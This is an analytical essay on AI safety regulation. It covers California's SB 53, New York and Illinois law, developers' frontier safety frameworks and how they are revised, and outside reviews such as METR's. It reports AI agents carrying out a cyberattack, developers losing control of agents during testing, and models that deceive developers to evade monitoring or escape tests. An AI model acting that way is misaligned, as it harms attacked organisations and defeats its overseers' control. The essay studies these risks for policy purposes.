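If Northlake, the invented developer that tests its models on 20 replica utility networks, is large enough, its framework must describe its approach to ten topics. Companies were already writing about several of these: the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards that follow, and the protection of unreleased model weights. Northlake must also explain how it reviews risks and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house, how it uses outside evaluators, how it draws on published standards and best practices, and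 how it responds to serious incidents. The remaining topics are internal governance, updates to the framework, and the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

The Act requires a framework to describe each topic but does not set a threshold. Northlake could apparently write in its framework that it rarely uses outside evaluators, as long as this was true.

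The Act also defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly. A single incident would have to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaped its developer's or user's control, or carried out a cyber attack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. Northlake mainly worries that unskilled people will use its model to break into utilities. The Act probably covers this if the user types one instruction and the model does the rest, but probably not if the user directs every step.

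Northlake must review its framework at least once a year and may change it at any time without permission. After a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The Act is unclear about which version binds the company before publication. If Northlake raised its threshold on Monday, released a model on Tuesday and published the change three weeks later, the attorney general could argue that the old version still applied on Tuesday.

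When Northlake releases a model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators, though it may redact trade secrets and security details. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

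The Office of Emergency Services may also designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is at least as strict as California's own rules on incident reporting. A developer can then declare that it will follow that text instead, and it violates California law if it doesn't comply. If CAISI, the federal testing body, published voluntary guidance on reporting incidents, California could designate it and make it binding on any developer that chose to follow it.

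A large developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces a penalty that depends on how severe the violation is. Only the attorney general can sue for it. The same penalty applies to a materially false or misleading statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk or follows its framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

### From a vetoed bill to a weaker law

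SB 53 replaced SB 1047, a much more demanding proposal by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. According to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), SB 1047 would have required the largest developers to undergo outside safety audits and build a "kill switch" for their models, and would have made them more clearly liable for harm. It would also have put duties on companies that rent out computing clusters. Experts told CSIS that even committed European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome.

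Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller models might be just as dangerous. He then asked a group of experts for advice.

The result, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), based its principles on "trust but verify". Developers know the most about their own models, so the state should trust them to design their safety practices, but others should be able to check their claims. *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say* (Jackson, 2025) reports that the experts thought outside evaluation especially important because developers do not always volunteer information about their testing and security.

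In July 2025, legislators added to SB 53 a duty to hire an outside evaluator, then removed it from the final text. Developers now have to disclose only the extent to which they used outside evaluators. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* (2025), earlier drafts let the attorney general revise the definitions that decide which companies the law covers. In the final version, a state department only recommends changes in those definitions to the legislature. SB 53 still selects companies by size, which was the governor's main objection to SB 1047.

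Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. Meta, OpenAI and Google's parent company had lobbied against it, saying they preferred federal rules, while Anthropic supported it (The San Francisco Standard's *Newsom signs AI safety law opposed by Meta, Google, OpenAI* (2025)).

The Act's findings are written evidence that company frameworks were a source for the law, a connection that is often hard to show for voluntary texts. Legislators wrote that major developers had "already voluntarily established" frameworks as an industry best practice, but that some did not report enough. It is unclear what California would have done without those frameworks. Legislators might have required them anyway, since Wiener's first bill already required a safety protocol. Alternatively, the existence of a practice that companies accepted may have helped a mild law pass after a strict one had failed. CSIS found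 this pattern across the states, where the heaviest proposals failed and those that resembled industry practice became law.

### What New York and Illinois add

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, and Illinois's SB 315 use the same basic mechanism. They differ mainly in timing and in who checks the company.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
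|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty begins | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | Optional | Optional | Every year from January 2028 |

These dates and deadlines come from METR. CSIS gives 15 days for Illinois, but METR cites the section of the Act that sets the 72-hour limit. New York also requires more detailed frameworks than California. Both states considered requiring outside evaluation but dropped the idea.

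The Illinois auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and the fee cannot depend on the findings. The developer must give the auditor whatever it reasonably needs, but can require the auditor to read sensitive material on the developer's premises. The auditor reports whether the developer substantially complied, explains any material deviations, recommends corrections and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

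This is far more specific than the White House accord's promise to work with an auditor, but neither requires the auditor to check whether the developer's models are safe. METR calls the Illinois audit procedural because the auditor checks only whether the developer followed its own framework.

From January 2027, a large developer must have a disclosure statement on file with Illinois to operate a frontier model there, and the state can fine it $1,000 a day for operating without one. The Illinois whistleblower provisions may also protect an employee who goes to the press, since one of them does not specify who must receive the employee's disclosure.

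### The measures that nine texts share

CSIS compared nine texts on governing advanced models. Six were state bills, including SB 1047, the three laws above, and proposals from Michigan and Massachusetts. The others were the Seoul commitments, the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, and Anthropic's proposal for legislation. All nine call for developers to adopt a safety framework, publish at least part of it, and assess and mitigate their models' risks.

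According to METR, signatories of the EU Code have to publish only a summary of their framework, and only if necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

The nine texts were also not developed independently. CSIS attributes their similarity to "coevolution", meaning that the same companies, researchers and campaign groups worked on many of them. Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU Code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford co-wrote the California report and was a vice-chair for the Code. Mostly the same companies commented on each text. The comparison is good evidence of what developers and legislators could both accept, but weaker evidence that these measures are enough. CSIS itself describes the four measures as a minimum.

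The laws differ much more on which harms count. The US laws concentrate on mass casualties and damage above $1 billion, whereas the EU also covers harms such as violations of fundamental rights. A company could use one framework for every jurisdiction, but the European version would have to cover more harms.

### Identical conduct, different legal results

Northlake and its rival Eastmere each test a new model on 20 replica networks. Each model breaks into four of them, and both companies release their models the next day without new safeguards. Northlake's framework promises safeguards after three successful attacks, while Eastmere's promises them after ten.

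Northlake has broken SB 53 and may owe up to $1 million. Eastmere took the same action with an equally dangerous model, but it has complied with its own framework.

Under California's law, a developer with a strict safety framework can be in violation for conduct that a vaguer framework would have allowed. Contracts work the same way. A builder who finishes on Saturday has broken a promise to finish by Friday, but might not have broken a promise to finish "soon". However, the builder can charge more for a firm date, while a developer gets nothing from California in return for a stricter framework, so the law gives it a reason to promise less.

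The strength of that reason depends partly on the size of the penalty. For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, California's maximum of $1 million per violation is 0.01% of revenue, while the EU's ceiling of 3% would be $300 million. Multiple violations could raise the California total, but it would take 300 maximum penalties to match the EU figure. The California Act doesn't specify whether releasing a model without the promised safeguards is one violation or a new one every day.

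If delaying the release by a month would cost Northlake $50 million in profit, breaking the promise and paying the maximum penalty once would be much cheaper. The penalty is therefore too small to make a company that cares only about money keep an expensive promise. It is also too small, by itself, to make a company delete such a promise from its framework.

The other consequences of a violation put stronger pressure on developers to promise less. A lawsuit can expose internal emails, frighten customers and help other people who want to sue. A cautious lawyer would tell Northlake to replace "we will" with "we may" and remove the number three. Higher penalties would make developers more careful to keep their remaining promises, but would also give them more reason to remove promises. The penalties would work much better if the law set a minimum that every framework had to meet.

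In defense of SB 53, John Bailey argues in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a good argument against putting tests into statute, but it does not rule out a minimum standard that a regulator can update.

A developer must also publish and justify any material change to its framework, so it can't weaken the framework quietly for long. This makes dropping an existing promise embarrassing. The requirement has less effect on a company that starts with a weak framework, and the Act does not require the justification to be good.

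The most ambitious defence of SB 53 is that the law is supposed to produce evidence for better rules later, and was never meant to settle how safe developers must be. *Trust but Verify*, a November report for the Carnegie Endowment (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026), describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may entrench bad rules, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious risks. On this view even a weak framework is useful, because legislators can see which company promised little, though this works only if they then act on it.

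The evidence must also be reliable. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The Carnegie report, however, says the approach gives government bodies the power to verify companies' claims. The text of SB 53 supports the critics more. It gives officials summaries and incident reports, but no power to test a model and no routine right to see the unredacted documents that companies must keep for five years. Ziosi and colleagues themselves say California needs to strengthen its evaluation capacity.

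### Keeping the voluntary policy separate

A developer can put its legally binding promises and its voluntary ones in separate documents instead of promising less. In December 2025, Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document.

Suppose Northlake's compliance document promises "appropriate tests" for cyber risks, and its voluntary policy contains the 20 networks and the alarm at three. If Northlake ignores the alarm, it will argue that it broke only the voluntary policy. The attorney general could reply that the Act defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risks, and that the voluntary policy fits this definition whatever Northlake calls it. Northlake could answer that the Act requires only one framework, which it has published. No court has decided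 the question.

The ban on misleading statements is harder to avoid, because it covers anything a developer says, in any document, about how it manages catastrophic risk. If Northlake still says on its website that it acts on the alarm after it has stopped doing so, that statement is false. But not every broken promise is a violation. Northlake may have meant the promise when it made it, and it has a defence if the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

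OpenAI's voluntary framework for disclosing cases in which its models misbehave goes well beyond SB 53. CNA's *California sues OpenAI over AI models' cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies* reports that OpenAI published the framework on 16 September 2026 and said it would favour transparency "even when significance is uncertain". Most types of critical incident under SB 53 involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. If an OpenAI model escaped from a test and only read a few public websites, OpenAI's framework would favour disclosure, but SB 53 probably would not require a report.

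There is a reasonable case for keeping such promises separate from the framework that the law enforces. A company may be willing to try an ambitious commitment only if a mistake won't bring a lawsuit, so a merged document might be weaker. But customers and journalists are likely to read the more impressive policy and assume that the law enforces it.

### How deception law reaches public promises

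A promise that SB 53 does not cover can still have legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. In general, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions, even if the company had no duty to make the claim.

If Northlake advertises that it tests every model on 20 replica networks but didn't test its latest model, the claim is false. A statement that it "cares deeply about safety" is too vague to disprove. A promise about future models falls between these two, and the FTC would have a better case if Northlake never intended to keep it or went on advertising it after giving up. The FTC would also have to show that the claim mattered to customers, which should be easier when the customer is a water company choosing a model than when it is someone who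 wants help with a birthday poem.

Londono applies this argument to the White House accord of September 2026. Because the developers made their commitments in public, the FTC might be able to punish those that break them, which would make the voluntary accord partly enforceable. But deception law has the same weakness as SB 53, since it punishes developers for making false promises but not for promising little.

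The FTC confirmed on 30 September, the day after the signing, that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible unfair or deceptive acts and harm to consumers (ABC News, *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). The investigation had reportedly been under way for months, so it cannot have begun as a way to enforce the accord (Keith, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, 2026).

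In October the FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about security incidents and safeguards, and for some marketing and privacy material, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. The FTC would need both kinds of document to compare what the companies told the public with what they did. It also reportedly plans to question their top executives, but it has not announced any violation.

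### Enforcement in California

There is no public record of a penalty under SB 53 in its first eleven months. Whether a developer has broken the law can depend on how its framework is worded. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI denied this, saying the safeguards applied only to models that combined high cyber capability with the ability to work autonomously for long periods. It called the framework's wording ambiguous.

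California's main case against OpenAI relies on law older than SB 53. On 16 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the company over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims, one under the state's Unfair Competition Law and one for public nuisance, and mentions none under SB 53. According to the complaint, about 700 agents took part in the attack over two and a half days, and OpenAI reported losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

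California's complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its development and testing, and Bonta calls the company's promises about safety and security deceptive, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. No court has ruled on the claims.

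Bonta may have had good reasons to prefer the older laws. The Hugging Face attack caused no known deaths or injuries, so it fits SB 53's definition of a critical incident poorly. To show that OpenAI violated its framework, the state would have to find a promise in it that covers the failure. A public nuisance claim depends instead on whether the conduct harmed or endangered the community, so a developer cannot avoid one by writing a vaguer framework.

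The suit also seeks remedies that SB 53 does not mention, including court orders to change how OpenAI works and the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, so the total depends on how the court counts violations. The two named defendants would owe $400,000 together for 80 incidents. If the court instead counted each person whom a misleading statement reached, a million people would mean $2.5 billion per defendant.

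### California's proposal to set the minimum itself

By the autumn of 2026, Newsom was reconsidering ideas from the bill he had vetoed. In September he ordered state agencies to recommend changes to the law, and on 18 November he presented their recommendations. These would have the state set baseline standards, rather than the companies, and would require independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

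If a state minimum required safeguards after three successful attacks out of 20, both Northlake and Eastmere would have broken it. Northlake could still promise to act after two, and might be penalized for breaking that promise, but Eastmere could no longer avoid a penalty by promising to act only after ten.

The recommendations also address the lack of verification. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that licensed verification organisations would turn the state's standards into tests and give regulators their unredacted findings. The state could withdraw a licence from an organisation that lacked independence or expertise. It might also assign auditors to companies instead of letting companies choose. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* quotes Rif Saurous of METR, who told a state Senate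 hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs so that the labs keep working with them. A state-assigned auditor would have less to lose by writing a critical report.

Developers would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical incident, and would have to report more kinds of incident. They would also have to show that they can shut down their models. Officials could order an immediate shutdown if there were compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of a model, and the developer could challenge the order in court. In an analysis that ended before the Hugging Face attack, CSIS found in June that the kill switch had lost support and that none of the newer bills it examined in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York contained one.

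The state could also limit the use of AI to design its successors. This would go much further than asking companies to describe their safety practices, and officials would need to decide how much automated research to allow. A related recommendation, that developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, would help officials make that decision.

California has already enacted some of the supporting parts. In September Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a system for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. The new standards and the shutdown power still need legislation. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, but Newsom leaves office in January. During his campaign, the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, supported one of the less controversial recommendations, funding for a public computing cluster.

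## What the frameworks promise and whether developers keep to them

A government depends on how much a developer's safety framework promises, whether the promise lasts, and whether the developer keeps it, unless the government sets its own minimum requirements, as California may do. Researchers can study the promises and their revisions from public documents, but most of the evidence on whether developers keep their promises is inside the companies.

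### What twelve frameworks promise

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the twelve companies that had kept their Seoul promise to publish a framework. It named six others that had not, including Mistral and Zhipu.

The 65 criteria come from risk management in older industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. SaferAI, the research group behind the study, scored each framework from 0% to 100% on each criterion, giving more credit for "we will" than for "we may consider". Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. G42 got 24%, Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, and Cohere came last with 8%. G42's third place should be treated with some caution because SaferAI had helped to write its framework.

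| Part of the framework | Median score | Score for combining the best practice on each criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governing the company's decisions | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The scores are low partly because of the benchmark, which Stelling and colleagues call aspirational, since nuclear engineers have had decades to develop their methods. The right-hand column is a fairer standard. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap is widest in governance. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero, although AI developers could imitate the risk officers and internal auditors that banks and airlines have long had.

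Nearly all the companies shared some gaps. Nine of the twelve scored zero on looking for kinds of risk not yet identified, and the other three scored at most 10%. Plans for preventing a loss of control over a model also scored low, with a median of 6%. No company promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Northlake, the invented developer that tests its models on replica utility networks, has the same problem because it has never said what yearly chance of a major blackout it would tolerate. Its threshold is reached when a model can break into a quarter of utility networks. That might be far too high if Northlake would tolerate only a one in 10,000 chance of a major blackout each year, or needlessly strict if it would tolerate one in 20. Without that number, an official cannot tell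 whether Northlake's safeguards are good enough even by its own standards.

The grades measure only whether a framework covers a topic, so a framework earns credit even for a threshold that is far too lenient. A high grade also doesn't prove that a framework makes anyone safer. The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report described the effectiveness of these frameworks as uncertain.

### How the promises change

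A grade also goes out of date when a company revises its framework. Zhu (*Silent Revision*, 2026) collected the public versions of the same twelve companies' frameworks and anything the companies had published about the changes. Seven companies had issued at least one new version. Zhu compared twelve pairs of successive versions, commitment by commitment, and asked whether someone reading only the company's own account would learn what had changed. A change counted as material if it altered, for example, a commitment's scope, its threshold or how firmly it bound the company.

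Companies gave some account of the revision in eight of the twelve pairs. Those eight pairs contained 392 material changes. The companies clearly announced 36% of these, named only the general subject of another 34% without saying what changed or in which direction, and left out the remaining 30%. Zhu's headline figure, that 64% of changes were "silent", combines the last two groups. The other four pairs were all from xAI, which published no account of its revisions.

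Google DeepMind's framework once had a threshold for AI that speeds up AI development to about twice the 2020–2024 rate. The next version referred only to substantial acceleration "from historical rates", although the company said in its announcement that it had sharpened its definitions. OpenAI weakened a promise to keep giving outside researchers and governments access for testing, and did not mention this in its twelve-item list of changes. Meta, by contrast, openly stated that its rule for high-risk models had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", even though this made its framework much weaker.

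Of the changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. If the 173 new commitments are also counted, these changes make up just under half of all material changes. That is less alarming, but adding a promise to publish a report does not make up for removing a promise to stop.

Zhu also found that companies failed to clearly announce 70% of the changes that weakened their frameworks, compared with 52% of those that strengthened them. Companies left out similar shares of each entirely (33% and 30%), so the gap is mostly because they described the weakening changes more vaguely when they did mention them.

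The classification is open to some doubt. Anthropic's Claude models did the first round of coding, and other runs and versions of Claude checked it, but Anthropic's own policy was among those studied. Zhu settled the disagreements, and no other person coded the changes independently. In a sample of fifty, changing the coder moved the main rates by only a few points, but every coder used the rules Zhu wrote.

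California requires a justification after a material change to a framework, and the EU's Code of Practice requires a changelog, but neither document has to list every commitment affected. Zhu proposes requiring a full list, and a company could comply by publishing a copy with the edits marked. Anthropic has done this for five revisions. In the one that Zhu checked in full, the marked copy showed all five material changes, while the written summaries omitted or were unclear about two of them. Any word processor can produce a marked copy, so it is hard to see a good objection to requiring one.

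### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released on 24 February 2026, is the policy's largest revision, but Anthropic did not publish a copy with the changes marked.

Anthropic's original policy of September 2023 committed it to pause training or delay release whenever its models became too capable for it to follow its own safety procedures. In October 2024 the company softened part of this commitment, saying it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk" if it could not put the required safeguards in place immediately. Its list of changes did not mention this one.

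Version 2.2, from May 2025, still committed Anthropic to act if a model in training matched or exceeded one that needed stronger protection against theft. The company would pause training until that protection was ready. But even then the promise to act alone was not quite unconditional, because the same version let Anthropic consider lowering its safeguards if a competitor reached dangerous capabilities without equivalent safeguards.

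Version 3.0 removed the unilateral pause. Anthropic now promises to delay only if it has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would then wait until it had a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or no longer believed it had a significant lead. The new version also separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and provides for regular public reports on risk.

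Anthropic said in an announcement that it wanted commitments that were "difficult but still achievable in the current environment". It argued that other risks needed action by the whole industry, and it preferred to restructure the policy before its models reached the higher capability levels. The argument has some force, because the public is hardly any safer if one developer stops work on a dangerous model and a less careful rival releases an equally dangerous one a month later.

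Critics have not accepted this. In November 2026 a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and the organisers cited the decision to drop the pause. Other researchers, cited by Stelling and colleagues, have a more specific worry that companies may all lower their standards together if they tie their safeguards to what competitors do. If Northlake and its rival Eastmere are level, and each promises to pause only when it is clearly ahead, neither has to pause, even if both think their models are dangerous and would rather stop. Anthropic also decides for itself whether it is in the lead.

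The second objection is the stronger one for a government, because governments most need a developer to hold back when several companies are racing. Anthropic's reasoning is a good argument for a rule that binds all of them, but a company that stopped alone could still help. If a leading company halted a profitable model, officials would have unusually convincing evidence of danger and might gain a few months to respond.

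Anthropic was candid about the pause but less thorough about the rest of the revision. Zhu counted 86 material changes, of which 56 weakened, removed or relocated a commitment, 4 strengthened one and 26 were additions. The company's account ran to more than 14,000 words but left out 27 of the changes, including the removal of a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

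### Whether companies kept their 2023 promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether companies kept the commitments they made to the Biden administration on testing, security and public reporting. Wang, Huang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and scored each of the 16 companies that had signed by July 2024. A company earned a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised.

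The companies' average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple, which had signed last, scored 13%. Companies that signed in the first round averaged 69%, and those that signed in the second averaged 45%.

The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 got zero. The paper reports an average of 17% for this area in its abstract and 22.9% in its results, but only the lower average fits its other figures. The area had three questions worth one point each, so the 16 companies could earn 48 points in total. Only five companies earned any points and none earned all three, so the total was at most 10 points, or 21%.

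The score measures what a company can show in public, which may be much less than what it does, so a zero does not prove that the company left its weights unprotected. The companies had not promised to publish their security arrangements, and describing them in detail could help a thief.

Other scores were probably too generous. All 16 companies got a point for joining a forum to share information because they belonged to a government-run consortium, whether or not they shared anything there. The highest average, 92%, was for marking AI-generated images and audio, but half of the companies got the points because they made no models that generate either. Companies could easily get points for the vaguest promises, such as "advancing privacy". The average of 53% is therefore a rough measure of public evidence, and actual compliance could be higher or lower. It also doesn't measure what the commitments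 achieved, since many of the companies might have tested their models without them.

The study's evidence ends in December 2024. The later studies by Stelling and Zhu do not update it because they measured what companies wrote. Most of what is known about companies' conduct since then comes from single cases. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report test results, although xAI's framework committed it to sharing those results. A watchdog's complaint about OpenAI in February 2026 ended in a dispute over what the company's framework meant.

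Anthropic disclosed one of the more serious lapses itself, in a risk report published in August 2026. The company runs filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters did not cover conversations with contractors from May 2025 until April 2026. Someone who read only Anthropic's policy during those eleven months could not have known this. The case also shows that counting lapses can mislead, because a company that looks for its own failures and publishes them will seem worse than one that does neither.

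### What an outside reviewer can establish

The same risk report led to the most thorough outside check so far of a developer's claim about its own threshold. Anthropic has set a threshold for AI that speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. By then, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. In August 2026 it said it did not believe its models had reached the threshold.

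METR spent 11 weeks examining this claim, using a private version of the risk report, test scores for unreleased models and interviews with Anthropic's researchers. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had by 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

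No reader of public documents could have reached that conclusion. The blogger thezvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the unreleased models made it clear that progress had sped up, and that the public models alone gave a much weaker case. An outside reviewer can also find that a company's reasoning falls short even when its conclusion may be right. METR judged in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's February 2026 report had not adequately supported the claim that the risk was very low. In May, METR (2026) said it expected the company to change the public version.

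But METR could not say for certain whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. METR's best estimate was that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The threshold is a doubling, which falls inside that range. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI. If other causes contributed the remaining 20%, AI alone made progress about 1.8 times as fast, just short of the threshold. Whether Anthropic has crossed it then depends on whether the other causes count. The estimate also covers only tasks that are easy to measure, and it describes October, three months after the models in the risk report.

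Ajeya Cotra, whose colleagues at METR carried out the investigation, was more confident. After reading their report, she wrote that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already. On 10 November Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, citing its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress rather than what it had observed in current models.

Other researchers cannot check METR's work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the companion to the review, reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. A second team might therefore have reached a different view from the same data.

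Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster and make the risks worse. That is a good reason not to publish the evidence, but it does not justify showing it to only one reviewer, since a government testing body could examine it in confidence and report whether it agreed.

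The terms of access matter as much as the reviewer's skill. For an October review of another part of the August report, METR's staff saw only Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge its reasoning but not the data behind it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. A government that relies on such a review should ask what the reviewer saw and who could have blocked the review's publication, because if a company can veto bad reviews, the published ones will look better than the full set.

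### How to tell learning from weakening

Developers have a serious argument for changing their frameworks. They wrote the first versions before they had much experience with dangerous capabilities, so some thresholds were bound to be wrong. Tests go out of date, and a company that promises a particular safeguard years ahead may later find a better one. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry group, adds that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards.

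The first part of this argument is about knowledge, while the Forum's point is about competition. A company that relaxes a rule because a rival did has learned about the market, but not about whether its own model is dangerous. Anthropic's case for dropping the pause was mostly about competition. The decision may still have been reasonable, but officials should not treat it as a correction based on new scientific evidence.

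When a developer changes a safety test because of something it has learned, outsiders should be able to check the change. Suppose Northlake's model breaks into four of 20 replica networks, when three are enough to set off the alarm. Northlake then discovers that the replicas lacked a defence common among real utilities. It improves the test and keeps its promise by rebuilding the replicas with that defence, leaving the alarm at three, publishing the reason and running the test again. The model now breaks into one.

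If Northlake instead keeps the old replicas and raises the alarm threshold to five, a model that could really break into a quarter of networks would escape notice about 41% of the time, up from 9%. Northlake could justify this only with evidence that the higher error rate was acceptable. Its case would be more convincing if the evidence dated from before the model failed, and if Northlake had a record of tightening its rules when evidence showed they were too loose.

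If companies began with rules that were too strict, those learning in good faith would mostly loosen them, so the 75% in Zhu's study does not prove bad faith. The new rule is often more revealing than the direction of the change. Google DeepMind may have had good reason to think that a doubling of the pace of research was a poor threshold, but it replaced that number with the word "substantially". A company that had learned to measure acceleration better would normally set a new number.

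xAI's revision of 2025 is harder to defend. A draft from February of that year set specific capability thresholds. In July the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of cyber skills, and in August it published a final framework without them. Stelling and colleagues also found that the final version replaced "would" with "may" in several places. The thresholds were only a draft, and xAI may have had a technical reason to drop them. But it published no explanation, so a government has no evidence of learning to set against the timing.

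## When a non-binding text changes what governments do

A developer can keep every promise in its safety framework without any government taking notice. The Tallinn Manual's rules have not changed since 2017, yet governments have accepted some, rejected others and rarely cited any in a dispute. International relations scholars were trying to explain such choices long before AI developers wrote safety frameworks. They call binding rules hard law and non-binding texts soft law, though one influential definition makes finer distinctions.

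### Why governments choose soft law

Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, rate agreements on three scales: how strongly they oblige the parties, how precise the rules are, and how far a third party, such as a court, may interpret and apply them. Hard law scores high on all three. An agreement is softer if it scores lower on any of them, so even a binding treaty is partly soft if its wording lets each state do as it likes.

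Texts that are all called "voluntary" can differ on these scales. The Seoul commitments were precise about when companies had to publish a framework, but vague about what counted as an intolerable risk. The White House accord of September 2026 is weak on all three scales. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, by contrast, is binding and enforceable but imprecise.

On this theory, states prefer hard law when cooperation would bring large benefits and cheating would be tempting and harmful. They choose soft law when a binding agreement would be hard to reach. *Hard vs. Soft Law* (Shaffer and Pollack, 2010) lists the usual reasons for this difficulty: many parties, uncertain facts, legislatures that may refuse to ratify, a politically sensitive subject, or gains that would go mostly to one side.

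All of these reasons for soft law apply to cyber operations and advanced AI. But so do the reasons for hard law, since a state can gain a great deal by hacking in secret, as can a developer by skipping its tests. The theory therefore explains why governments started with soft texts better than it predicts whether those texts will work. Abbott and Snidal also think that soft law is sometimes a "way station" to harder law but is often preferable on its own terms, so a voluntary text has not failed merely because no legislature enacted it.

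### When soft law works against hard law

Most earlier scholars treated soft law as a way to prepare for a treaty or fill in its details. Shaffer and Pollack argue that governments also use soft law to undermine hard law. A government that dislikes a binding rule, but lacks the support to replace it, may promote a soft-law text that conflicts with it. Their main example is the dispute between the United States and the European Union over genetically modified food.

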